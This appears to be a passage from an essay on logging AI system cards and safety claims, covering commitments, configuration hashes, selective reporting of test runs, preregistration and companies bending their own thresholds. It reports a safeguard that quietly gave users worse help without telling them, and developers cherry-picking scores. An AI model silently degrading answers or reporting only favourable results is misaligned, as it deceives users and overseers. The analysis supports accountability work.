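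Each field's commitment becomes a leaf of a small hash tree, and the tree's root goes into the record. To reveal one field, the company gives the recipient the value, the salt and the few hashes that connect the commitment to the root. The other fields stay hidden. A government tester could receive the full biological results in June and confirm from the log that the company had committed to those results at launch.

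Reilly wants the company to sign each disclosure together with the recipient's name, so that it could trace a leak. A careful leaker could get around this by removing the name and signature and passing on only the value, the salt and the tree hashes, which anyone could still check against the log.

A commitment also does not oblige the developer to reveal anything. Reilly designed the scheme so that an organisation can erase personal data from an append-only record by destroying the value and the salt. The commitment remains, but nobody can open it. A developer could use the same procedure to erase an unfavourable test result. It would have to log the erasure and give a reason, which would attract attention, but the result would be gone. The simplest protection is for the developer to give a regulator the value and the salt on the day it logs the commitment.

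(Reilly also cautions that a field with few possible values remains guessable after erasure. That is true only for someone who kept the salt, as the draft's own security section makes clear.)

Reilly proposes five types of record:

- a description of one AI system in use, with its purpose, its model and the degree of human oversight
- an event, such as a revision, an evaluation, an incident or a suspension
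- a periodic statement of which systems the register covers
- a notice that the organisation has erased a field
- a disclosure that reveals chosen fields to one recipient.

The first four go into a register built as a hash chain. The register's operator signs the latest hash at least once a day, and immediately after an incident. To correct a record, the organisation adds a revision with the changed fields and the number of the entry it replaces, like the "replaces" field for Heron 2. The public could read some fields of each record, while auditors and customers could ask for others.

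The draft suits a hospital that uses AI better than it suits the company that built the model. Its model field holds the provider, the model family and a version "as known to the operator", which in the sample record is only "vendor-x/model-family/2026-05". The draft hides evaluations by default, which may make sense for a hospital's internal checks but would defeat the purpose of a system card. A hospital could add the hash of the developer's log entry to its own record, so that an auditor could find the card that applied when the hospital adopted the model.

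Reilly, a consultant in Florida, posted this first version as an individual draft on 16 August 2026, and it will expire in February 2027 unless renewed. It does not describe a working register. The text requires a commitment for every field, but the sample record has commitments only for the hidden ones.

### Records of refusals, training runs and model files

A refusal rate in a system card comes from a test, and customers may want to know what happens in daily use. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes logging each request to a model that generates text or images. The developer's system would create one record when the request arrives, before any safety check, and a second one for the outcome. In a complete log:

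> requests = refusals + generated answers + errors

An auditor who found a request without an outcome would know that a record was missing. But the equation would still balance if the developer left out both the request and its outcome, and Kamimura acknowledges that the scheme cannot detect a request that nobody logged.

Kamimura, who works for the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, posted the fourth revision of the proposal as an individual draft on 24 October 2026. An incident in January 2026 prompted the proposal. According to the draft, xAI's Grok produced millions of harmful images while the company insisted that its moderation was working. The records would contain hashes of the prompts instead of their text, and developers would control who could query them. The draft doesn't require a salt, so anyone who obtained the records could test a guess at what a user had typed.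 The fields for the model and the content policy are optional, so a valid record might not show which model had refused a prompt. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft, and Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else.

Logging every request can also be slow. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that signs a receipt for each decision by a safety filter. On one computer, it handled about 240 requests a second when it saved each record to disk before replying, and about 27,000 when it didn't, though a crash could then wipe out the latest records. A log of safety documents would have too few entries to face this problem. The receipts identify the exact filter rules, but the prototype doesn't check the model name that the caller supplies.

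Other projects start from the model's files. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes software, developed at Intel Labs, for recording how a model was made. It hashes the data and model files that enter and leave each stage of training. It runs each stage in a protected area of the processor, which signs a record of the software and files involved. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. Verifiers can access the log, while the data and the model can stay confidential.

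Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. The prototype increased training time by less than 8%. They note that graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, still had poor support for this kind of signed record. If that support improved, a developer could use Atlas to show that the model in its system card came from a particular training run.

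Atlas builds on Rekor, the log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore already runs at scale, and anyone can read its log. To sign a file, a user proves control of an email address or another online identity and gets a certificate that lasts for minutes, so there is no long-lived secret key to guard. Rekor then records the signature and the file's hash. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, using Sigstore or an ordinary key. Someone who downloads the model can check that nobody has altered it since the publisher signed it.

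The tool works well for models that people can download. Users of Claude or ChatGPT never receive the model's files, so they have nothing to hash. Anthropic or OpenAI could publish a hash of the weights, the numbers that training produces, but an outsider couldn't compare it with the model that answered a question.

A smaller project, PRML, records the criteria for a test. Before running the test, the tester writes nine items in a file, hashes the file and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. The tester can also enter the hash in Rekor, according to the project's page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. In October 2026 someone used the tool to record six pass marks for a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-generated text, before the main run. According to the tool's page on PyPI, an index of Python software, a timestamp does not prove that the run came later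 or that its result is true.

None of these projects targets system cards or safety frameworks, and none of the 39 related titles on the IETF page mentions them. If anyone has published a design for a log of such documents, it is not well known. The closest equivalent for frameworks may be the hashed collection used in Zhu's study, a copy of which is in a long-term archive. However, Zhu is an outsider, and no developer has signed the list.

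A developer could create a log entry with cryptographic tools that already exist. It could write the fields of the Heron 2 entry in a short text file, sign the file with Sigstore and record the file's hash in Rekor. Rekor would not publish the text file or the card, so the developer would have to post both and deposit copies elsewhere. Readers would also have to agree on a format, and somebody would have to watch for new entries.

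### What counts as the same model

The model field could hold a hash of the weights, which would change if the developer retrained the model even slightly. But the hash would cover only one part of the system a customer uses.

| Change | Hash of the weights | Possible effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) | Same | The model refuses more, or fewer, requests |
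| New classifier (a program that screens requests or answers) | Same | Some requests get no answer, or one from another model |
| Lower reasoning level, so that the model works for less time | Same | Worse results on hard problems |
| Routing of some requests to a smaller model | Same for both models | Weaker answers to those requests |
| Storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory | Different | Often too small to notice |

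A model's behaviour can change a great deal while the hash of its weights stays the same, and the hash can change when the behaviour hardly does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, share a system card. In the card's June 2026 changelog, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" in several charts. It also changed the effort level listed for Fable's best score on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". Readers could not have used a hash of the shared weights to tell which configuration or effort level had produced a score.

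A fuller entry could contain separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers, the routing rules and the available reasoning levels. The developer could use salted commitments for the confidential parts and combine everything into one configuration hash, as in the Heron 2 entry. If the developer changed only the system prompt, the configuration hash would change but the weights hash would stay the same. An auditor with the salts could check what had changed.

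Such a record would be tedious to maintain. Developers adjust their products often and may try several versions on different users at the same time, so one product could have a dozen configurations at once. If every adjustment needed an entry, the important ones would be hard to find among the trivial ones. If the developer decided which adjustments mattered, it would have the same discretion it now has over changelogs. A workable rule might require a new entry whenever a change affects a claim in the card, such as a refusal rate or the description of a safeguard.

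### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguard

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows how much a developer can alter without retraining a model. The first version of Fable's card described a safeguard that would make it quietly give worse help with building advanced language models, for example with designing specialised chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

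The card listed three possible methods. In prompt modification, the developer's software changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often stored in a separate file, and leaves the original weights unchanged. With any of these methods, the hash of the main weights could have been the same for the customers who got worse answers as for everyone else.

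Anthropic gave up the secrecy within days, it told Fortune (2026). According to a company statement that Willison reproduced, Opus 4.8, an older model, took over flagged requests, and developers using Anthropic's API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard partly to launch quickly. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it explained in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

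A log entry for the revised card would have needed separate dates for the document and the system. Anthropic said the visible safeguard would arrive "starting this week", so the card may not have matched the product for a time. The revised card's discussion of the model's welfare also keeps some passages about the first safeguard, labeled as such. The card therefore describes two systems, and its entry would need to identify both.

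The users who objected knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had written it down. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, raises the worry that a company could make similar changes without disclosing them, and could aim them at a political party or a single person. It also points out that the safeguard conflicted with Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic had trained Claude towards this standard before adding the safeguard as separate software.

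Forethought wants companies to publish a "system spec", a commitment covering everything between the user's request and the answer. A company could log the spec like any other document. It would be easier to maintain than a list of hashes, because a promise not to secretly degrade answers stays the same when the system prompt changes. But outsiders could not tell from the log whether the company was keeping its commitment, and Forethought expects enforcement to depend at first on employees willing to report violations.

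### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone further in tying a log to the software that handles a request. Some AI features on its devices need more computing power than a phone has, so the phone sends the request to Apple's servers. When Apple introduced this system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, it promised that the servers would not keep users' data and that outsiders could check the software. The check works as follows:

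1. Apple enters the hashes of each release of the server software in a public append-only log, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. A server's hardware measures the software it is running and signs the result. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Before sending a request, the phone compares the attestation with the log.
4. If the software is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it doesn't send the request.

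Apple could run software that isn't in the log on a server, but its customers' phones would not use that server. This gives Apple a much stronger reason to log its software than a developer has to log a PDF. Certificate logs depend on browsers in a similar way.

The same idea could connect a system card to a running model. The hospital could set its software to send patient records only to servers whose attested configuration matched a logged card for Heron 2. Heron Labs would have to use suitable hardware and let researchers or auditors inspect the software behind each hash, since a matching hash does not show what the software does. It would also have to log every change before putting it into service.

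Apple had an advantage that few AI developers share, because it makes the phone, the server and the software on both. Most people reach a chatbot through a web browser, which doesn't check the server's software against a log. Apple designed its system to protect privacy, so its log can show that a request went to approved software, but it doesn't describe what the model might do wrong, which is the subject of a system card.

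### Detecting changes from the outside

Without attestation, outsiders can still ask a model the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics. Wikipedia articles are fairly neutral, so a refusal probably reflects the topic more than the wording. The system repeats the test biweekly and posts the results on a public website.

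The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the requests. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. The tests also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues mention the war in Gaza and a bill in Texas as possible connections, without claiming to know the cause. Outside testing could not show them whether OpenAI had changed the weights, a filter or the model's instructions.

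A log of configurations would make such results more useful. If OpenAI had logged a new classifier in August, the researchers would have had a likely explanation for the refusals about Israel. Without an entry, they could have asked OpenAI why the answers differed in August when the log showed no change. The discrepancy would not prove that OpenAI had hidden a change, because models can answer the same question differently by chance. Repeating each question many times would help to separate chance from a real change.

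General tests would probably have missed Fable 5's safeguard. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 3,121 requests would include about one affected request, and a slightly worse answer is much harder to spot than a refusal. To find the safeguard, a tester would have had to suspect it already, ask many questions about training language models, preferably from several accounts, and compare the answers with those from an unrestricted version.

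## What was never entered: omitted tests and unpublished versions

The made-up company Heron Labs could mislead the hospital without tampering with its log. Suppose it ran its refusal test ten times before launching Heron 2, got ten different scores and logged only the highest. Every inclusion proof and consistency proof would still succeed, because the company left out the other nine scores rather than altering or removing an entry.

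A log has integrity if its old entries are still there and unchanged. It has completeness if it contains everything it should. A hash tree gives strong evidence of integrity but none of completeness, because its root depends only on the submitted entries.

If OpenAI had left the short-lived version of its Astra launch post out of a log, outsiders could still have found it in web archives. They have no such check for a test result that never left the company.

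### The best of ten runs

Suppose Heron 2 refuses 91% of the harmful requests on average, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 points. If the runs are independent and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n runs is:

> expected best = average + c(n) × standard deviation

To find c(10), let Φ(x) be the chance that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten runs do is Φ(x)^10, which equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933 and x is 1.50. So the best score has an even chance of being at least 1.50 standard deviations above the average. Its expected value is slightly higher, at 1.54, because the best run occasionally scores very high.

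| Number of runs | c(n) | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

If Heron Labs logged only its best run, it could expect to report that the model refused about 94% of harmful requests instead of 91%. The share it failed to refuse would appear to fall by a third, from 9% to 6%, even though the model had not changed.

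Real scores can follow this formula closely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve set-ups ten times each on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems. One set-up used the model Qwen3-32B at a setting that should remove deliberate randomness. It averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the formula predicts that the best of the ten runs will beat the average by 2.8 points. The actual best was 25.2%, which is 2.9 points above the average.

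The formula can also overestimate the gain from picking the best run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times at low effort and averaged 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. The formula predicts that the best of five runs would score 2.1 points above the average. But 48 of the tasks gave the same score every time, and the published figures imply that four runs tied at 91.62% while one fell to 87.62%, which puts the best run only 0.8 points above the average.

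A developer can raise its score far more by varying the test than by repeating it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores on the open-ended form were 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras attributes these gaps to the measurement, since the two forms also used different grading methods. A developer that tried both forms and logged only the better score could gain more points than Heron Labs would from a hundred reruns.

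Running a test many times is acceptable if the developer reports all the runs or chooses among them by a fixed rule. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of speeding up programs, uses the run with the median score on each task. Tencent's Hy4-Preview scored between 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds, and its reported score was 36.5%, close to its average of 35.8%.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

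The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two anonymous models to produce a ranking that companies like to advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Meta tested another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

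Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, the expected best score would be about two standard deviations above their average. To see how much chance could matter, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the gap between the identical copies is unsurprising. Still, a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places.

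The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but reports it inconsistently: about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.)

Choosing the best of several candidate models is a normal part of development, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once. Chatbot Arena could enforce these rules because the votes take place on its own website, but no outsider has that control when a developer tests a model on its own computers.

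### Numbered runs and automatic logging

If Heron Labs had to number its runs, a customer who saw only run 7 could ask about the others. Reilly's draft has readers check a register's entry numbers for gaps. But the numbers reveal omitted tests only if each run gets its number before anyone knows the result, from a counter that the company cannot reset. Otherwise staff could run the test nine times privately and then start the official count at 1.

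Evaluation software could assign the numbers automatically. The software behind *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) writes to an append-only file before and after every call to a model. An interrupted run can resume only if the existing file matches the beginning of a plan fixed in advance. When the run ends, the software hashes every file so later checks can detect changes.

These records are in the run's own folder, which whoever controls the computer could delete. To make a deletion detectable, the software would have to send an entry to an outside log before asking the model the first question. An abandoned run would then leave a start entry with no result, much as a missing outcome would show up in Kamimura's log of refusals.

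Most current software falls far short of this. *Hearsay* (2026) graded how well sixteen frameworks for running AI agents protect their session records. Fourteen got the lowest grade, and the other two got the next grade up.

Even with better software, a developer could still run the model without it. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that even when a lab's inspection tools are open source, outsiders cannot confirm that the lab used them or that a transcript is complete. Hardware attestation could show which software produced a logged run, but it could not rule out that the developer had run the same test elsewhere on another copy of the weights.

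### Committing to a test in advance

Researchers in medicine and psychology often publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, a practice called preregistration. Heron Labs could do the same by logging the hash of its 400 test requests, its grading rules, the number of runs and how it would combine the scores. If it promised the average of three runs and later reported the best of ten, readers could see the discrepancy.

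Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" but preregistered the main study in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested whether safety scores hold up when a model runs inside extra software, as it does in many products. (The comparison of question formats came later. Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data but labels it exploratory.) After registering the main study, Gringras realised that the questions meant to test sycophancy did not measure a safety property, so Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. The addendum lets readers see that the plan changed and why.

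A plan protects against selection only if its author wrote it before seeing the results. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) has a rule that "silent deviation voids the gate", meaning that an undeclared departure from the plan invalidates the result. Yet its first plan was written while the run was under way. According to the paper, nobody had read any of the answers by then, but a timestamp cannot confirm that.

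The problem is worse for models that are already available. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that a researcher can try many prompts on a released model, find one that gives the desired answer and then "preregister" it. They propose that researchers commit to running the study on the next suitable model to be released, which the researchers cannot have tried.

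The researchers tested the method on questions whose true answers they knew, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). They registered eleven combinations of prompts and settings in March 2026. The first eligible model released afterwards was Grok 4.20. Seven false results from the previous model could be checked against it, and six did not recur. Across twenty models, the method would have blocked about 73% of the false results, but a prompt that produces a false result on one model sometimes does so on the next one too.

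The method suits outside researchers better than developers, because Heron Labs can use Heron 3 long before the public can. Heron Labs could log its plan before training the model. It could also log the hash of the finished weights, then let an outside tester choose new questions and run the test, so that the company could not try them beforehand.

Some researchers want preregistration to become routine. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks journals and conferences to encourage or require it, and to ask researchers how many configurations they tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether a test's designers publicly registered their plans before building it. Journals can refuse papers that lack this information, but they can't enforce the same rule for system cards, which developers publish themselves.

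### What happened with clinical trials

Medicine has tried public registration on a much larger scale. Before a clinical trial begins, its organisers are supposed to register its primary outcomes, which are the main results by which they will judge the treatment, and its secondary outcomes, which are additional measures. Without a public list, they could measure twenty things and report only the three that improved.

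ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, gives each trial a permanent number. The organisers can edit the entry, but the site keeps dated earlier versions for readers to compare. A reader can therefore find the outcomes listed just before the trial began, even if the current entry lists different ones. The registry doesn't use a hash tree, so readers rely on the US National Library of Medicine, which runs it, to preserve the history.

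*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) used these histories and published trial protocols to compare the outcomes specified before each trial with those reported in the article. It covered every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The articles left out 19 of the 97 primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without labeling them as new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58.

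| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The Lancet took an average of 150 days to publish its letters from Goldacre and colleagues. JAMA told the team that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people overseeing the registries. Editors at Annals wrote that pre-specification was important but "not an altar at which to worship". The New England Journal of Medicine replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

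The study did not assess whether the changes harmed patients or altered the trials' main conclusions. It had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it cannot show how much switching the registries prevented. It does show that switching remained common even though anyone could detect it from the registry, and that many articles were published without anyone making the authors declare their changes.

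AI evaluations are also easier to hide than clinical trials. A trial involves patients, hospitals and an ethics committee, any of whom might ask what happened to it. A developer can run an evaluation overnight, and perhaps only two or three employees will know about it.

### Schedules and signed claims of completeness

A publication schedule lets outsiders see that a report is missing, but not what it would have contained. If Heron Labs had promised a test report every quarter, anyone could see that the October report had not arrived. The European Union now requires many AI providers to publish a summary of each model's training data. A few days after enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 published summaries and estimated that another 20 were overdue. Outsiders can make such a count only if they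 know which models exist and what their developers must publish.

Where outsiders lack that knowledge, the company could sign a statement of what its log covers. Reilly's draft calls this a Register Completeness Attestation. It is meant for an organisation's list of the AI systems it uses, but Heron Labs could adapt it to test runs:

```
scope              all refusal tests on any version of Heron 2
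discovery method   billing records of the company's main computing cluster
period             1 May to 9 June 2026
known gaps         tests on other computers
count              10 runs, as of log entry 211
attesting role     head of evaluations
```

The fields follow Reilly's list. Reilly recommends a new attestation at least every quarter and requires one whenever the scope changes.

If the signature is valid and outsiders hold a tree head that covers the attestation, they can be sure that someone with the company's key made this claim by that date. They can also count the logged runs to check the figure of ten. They have to take the company's word that staff searched the billing records, that the search would have found every run on the cluster, and that the company knew of no other gaps. An organisation that finds its systems only by asking staff to declare them can still issue a valid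 attestation, though Reilly advises readers to treat it as weak evidence.

Reilly states that the attestation does not detect omissions. It becomes useful if other evidence of an omission turns up later. If a former employee produced the result of an eleventh run on the main cluster from 20 May, Heron Labs could not reply that it had never claimed to log every run, because it had signed that claim. Reilly suggests that readers look for such evidence in independent records, such as payments to AI suppliers. For a developer, the equivalent might be an auditor's own copy of the cluster's bills.

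A company could also define the scope narrowly. If Heron Labs limited the scope to "official pre-release tests", it could call the other nine runs unofficial and sign the attestation honestly. Readers would at least see the word "official" and could ask what it excluded.

### Models released without a system card

Missing system cards are easier to find than missing test runs, because a monitor can compare the log with the developer's list of products. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author reported that they could find no public safety results for Pro, although OpenAI had published the model's scores on several capability tests.

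Mahajan and the co-author had noticed the pattern by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology test on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, and it had no card either. Readers then pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, in 2025, and that Pro was probably the same underlying model with extra software to produce several lines of reasoning and select the best. The two added a prominent correction but maintained that the whole system could be more dangerous than the model alone.

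OpenAI had already described the Pro version of GPT-5 as the Thinking model with a setting that uses more parallel computing, and had tested it separately for biological risks because the extra computing could improve performance and the model was close to the High threshold. By April 2026, the policy was clearer. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats results for the standard model as "strong proxies" for Pro and says OpenAI tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

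OpenAI may have published no card for GPT-5.4 Pro because it judged that the Thinking card was enough for both products, and it may have run internal tests that it did not publish. If a log had required an entry for every product on sale, OpenAI would have had to log a card for Pro or state that the Thinking card covered it.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises research firm SemiAnalysis's study of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had one by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested some of those models privately, but a log with no entry for a model would look the same whether its developer had hidden a bad result or never run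 a test.

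## False or broken claims that are recorded correctly

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) promises customers: "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." If xAI entered the card in a log, anyone could later prove that the company had published this sentence, and by what date. The log would not show whether xAI's software ever switches a customer to a weaker model.

A reader may want to know whether the text of a safety claim is unchanged (integrity), whether the claim was true when the developer made it (truth), and whether the developer did what it promised (compliance). Only the first is a question about the document. Suppose the made-up company Heron Labs has promised in its safety framework to pause training if a model crosses a certain threshold:

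| | Question about Heron Labs | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Did the first card for Heron 2 give a refusal rate of 97%? | The log entry and a copy of the card |
| Truth | Did the model refuse 97% of the harmful requests in the test? | The model's answers and the company's grading of them |
| Compliance | Did the company pause training when a model crossed the threshold? | Training records, and agreement on what counts as crossing it |

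A false claim need not be a lie: Heron Labs' 97% was a grading mistake.

### The argument against trusting permanent records

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between AI and blockchains, calls it a misconception that recording a model's training data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. The same argument applies to transparency logs, which also preserve entries without checking whether they are true.

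They begin with training data. A record that a developer used certain data is not proof that it did. Even if the record is accurate, the model's behaviour also depends on the training procedure and the computers involved. Someone who knew all of this still could not confirm that it had produced a given set of weights, because most training involves randomness. And someone who had the weights could not reliably find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. (The point about randomness is too strong as they put it, "even in principle". Elsewhere in the survey they describe a way to repeat training exactly by logging some of the rounding decisions.)

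They then consider a record that model X received question Y and gave answer Z. The record alone does not show that X produced Z. Even with proof that it did, a reader would not know whether X deserves trust, and a hash of X's weights would hardly help. On a related misconception about detecting AI-generated content, Allen and colleagues write that a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth".

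This argument shows that permanence is not enough for trust, but a permanent record can still be useful. The log establishes what Heron Labs claimed and when, so somebody trying to show that the company misled the hospital only has to prove that the claim was false.

Evidence against a logged claim has to come from outside the log, such as from a former employee's transcripts. The claim also has to be specific enough to be false, like a refusal rate on a named test. "We test our models rigorously" is probably too vague, and a company worried about its permanent record may prefer claims like that.

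### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The safety framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025 contained an unusually specific commitment. Its criterion for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of questions for measuring honesty. The tester asks the model each question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks in a neutral setting what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model's beliefs are consistent and its first answer contradicts them.

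Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave that model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway and did not mention its limit in the card. It suggested that safety training might be partly responsible for the high rate, because the training had taught the model to answer any request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. It also said the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. xAI acknowledged that people could still use the model for general chat, and said this was why it ran most of its usual safety tests.

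Gallagher counts the release as a case of a company ignoring its own rules, and says that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent than when it only chats. According to Gallagher, xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. xAI was vaguer in the card itself, where it never claimed an exemption.

xAI had a better defence in the framework itself, which allowed that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills released only to trusted defenders, whereas xAI sold Grok Code Fast 1 to businesses through its API and through partners. On a plain reading, xAI broke its own rule, but the exception is loose enough for the company to argue otherwise, and a log could not show which reading is right.

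A log would have added little in August 2025, when both documents were public and nobody disputed their wording. It would have been more useful later, for tracking changes to the MASK limit. The December version of xAI's framework kept the limit (xAI, 2025), but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer had it or any other numerical threshold (xAI, 2026).

The test used for the limit was also changing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of the MASK questions. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's AI model catalogue, gives two rates for an earlier model, one above the limit and one below it.

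| Model | MASK dishonesty rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | xAI |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | xAI |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Microsoft |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Microsoft |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Gallagher, who calls it an honesty rate, apparently by mistake |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% (modified test) | xAI |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | Not reported | xAI |

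The framework did not specify which mode had to pass. xAI gave no score for the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 because the test's instructions interfere with those of the individual agents. By August 2026 the company was using MASK-Rectified. In the changelog for the Grok 4.6 card, xAI listed MASK among the results it had "corrected", without giving the old or new figure.

Developers could avoid some of this confusion by logging the test along with the limit. If xAI had included a hash of the MASK questions and the settings for running them, "less than 1 out of 2" would have referred to one specific test, and switching to different questions would have required a new entry.

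### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous safeguard

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a sentence meant. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against OpenAI's intentions). OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

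OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, and it had no robust way to test for that. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. (This account of OpenAI's position is second-hand. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which criticised the release.)

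Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, a safeguard that depends on an ability the company cannot reliably measure may never take effect unless the company assumes the ability is present until tests show otherwise.

Logging the framework would have established its wording, but the two sides would still have disagreed about what it meant. Logging OpenAI's interpretation could have helped more. If the company had logged a note in 2025 saying that the safeguard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, critics could have objected before any model depended on that interpretation, and nobody could have suspected OpenAI of adopting it because a model was ready to ship. Someone would still have had to decide who was right, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to do so before a release.

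### Running the test inside attested hardware

Attestation, which Apple's phones use to check a server's software, could also support the truth of a test result. Heron Labs could run its refusal test like this:

1. A protected area of a processor loads the test software, and the processor computes a hash of it.
2. An outside tester sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs the number together with the hash.
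3. The software hashes the model's weights and the 400 requests, runs the model and grades its answers.
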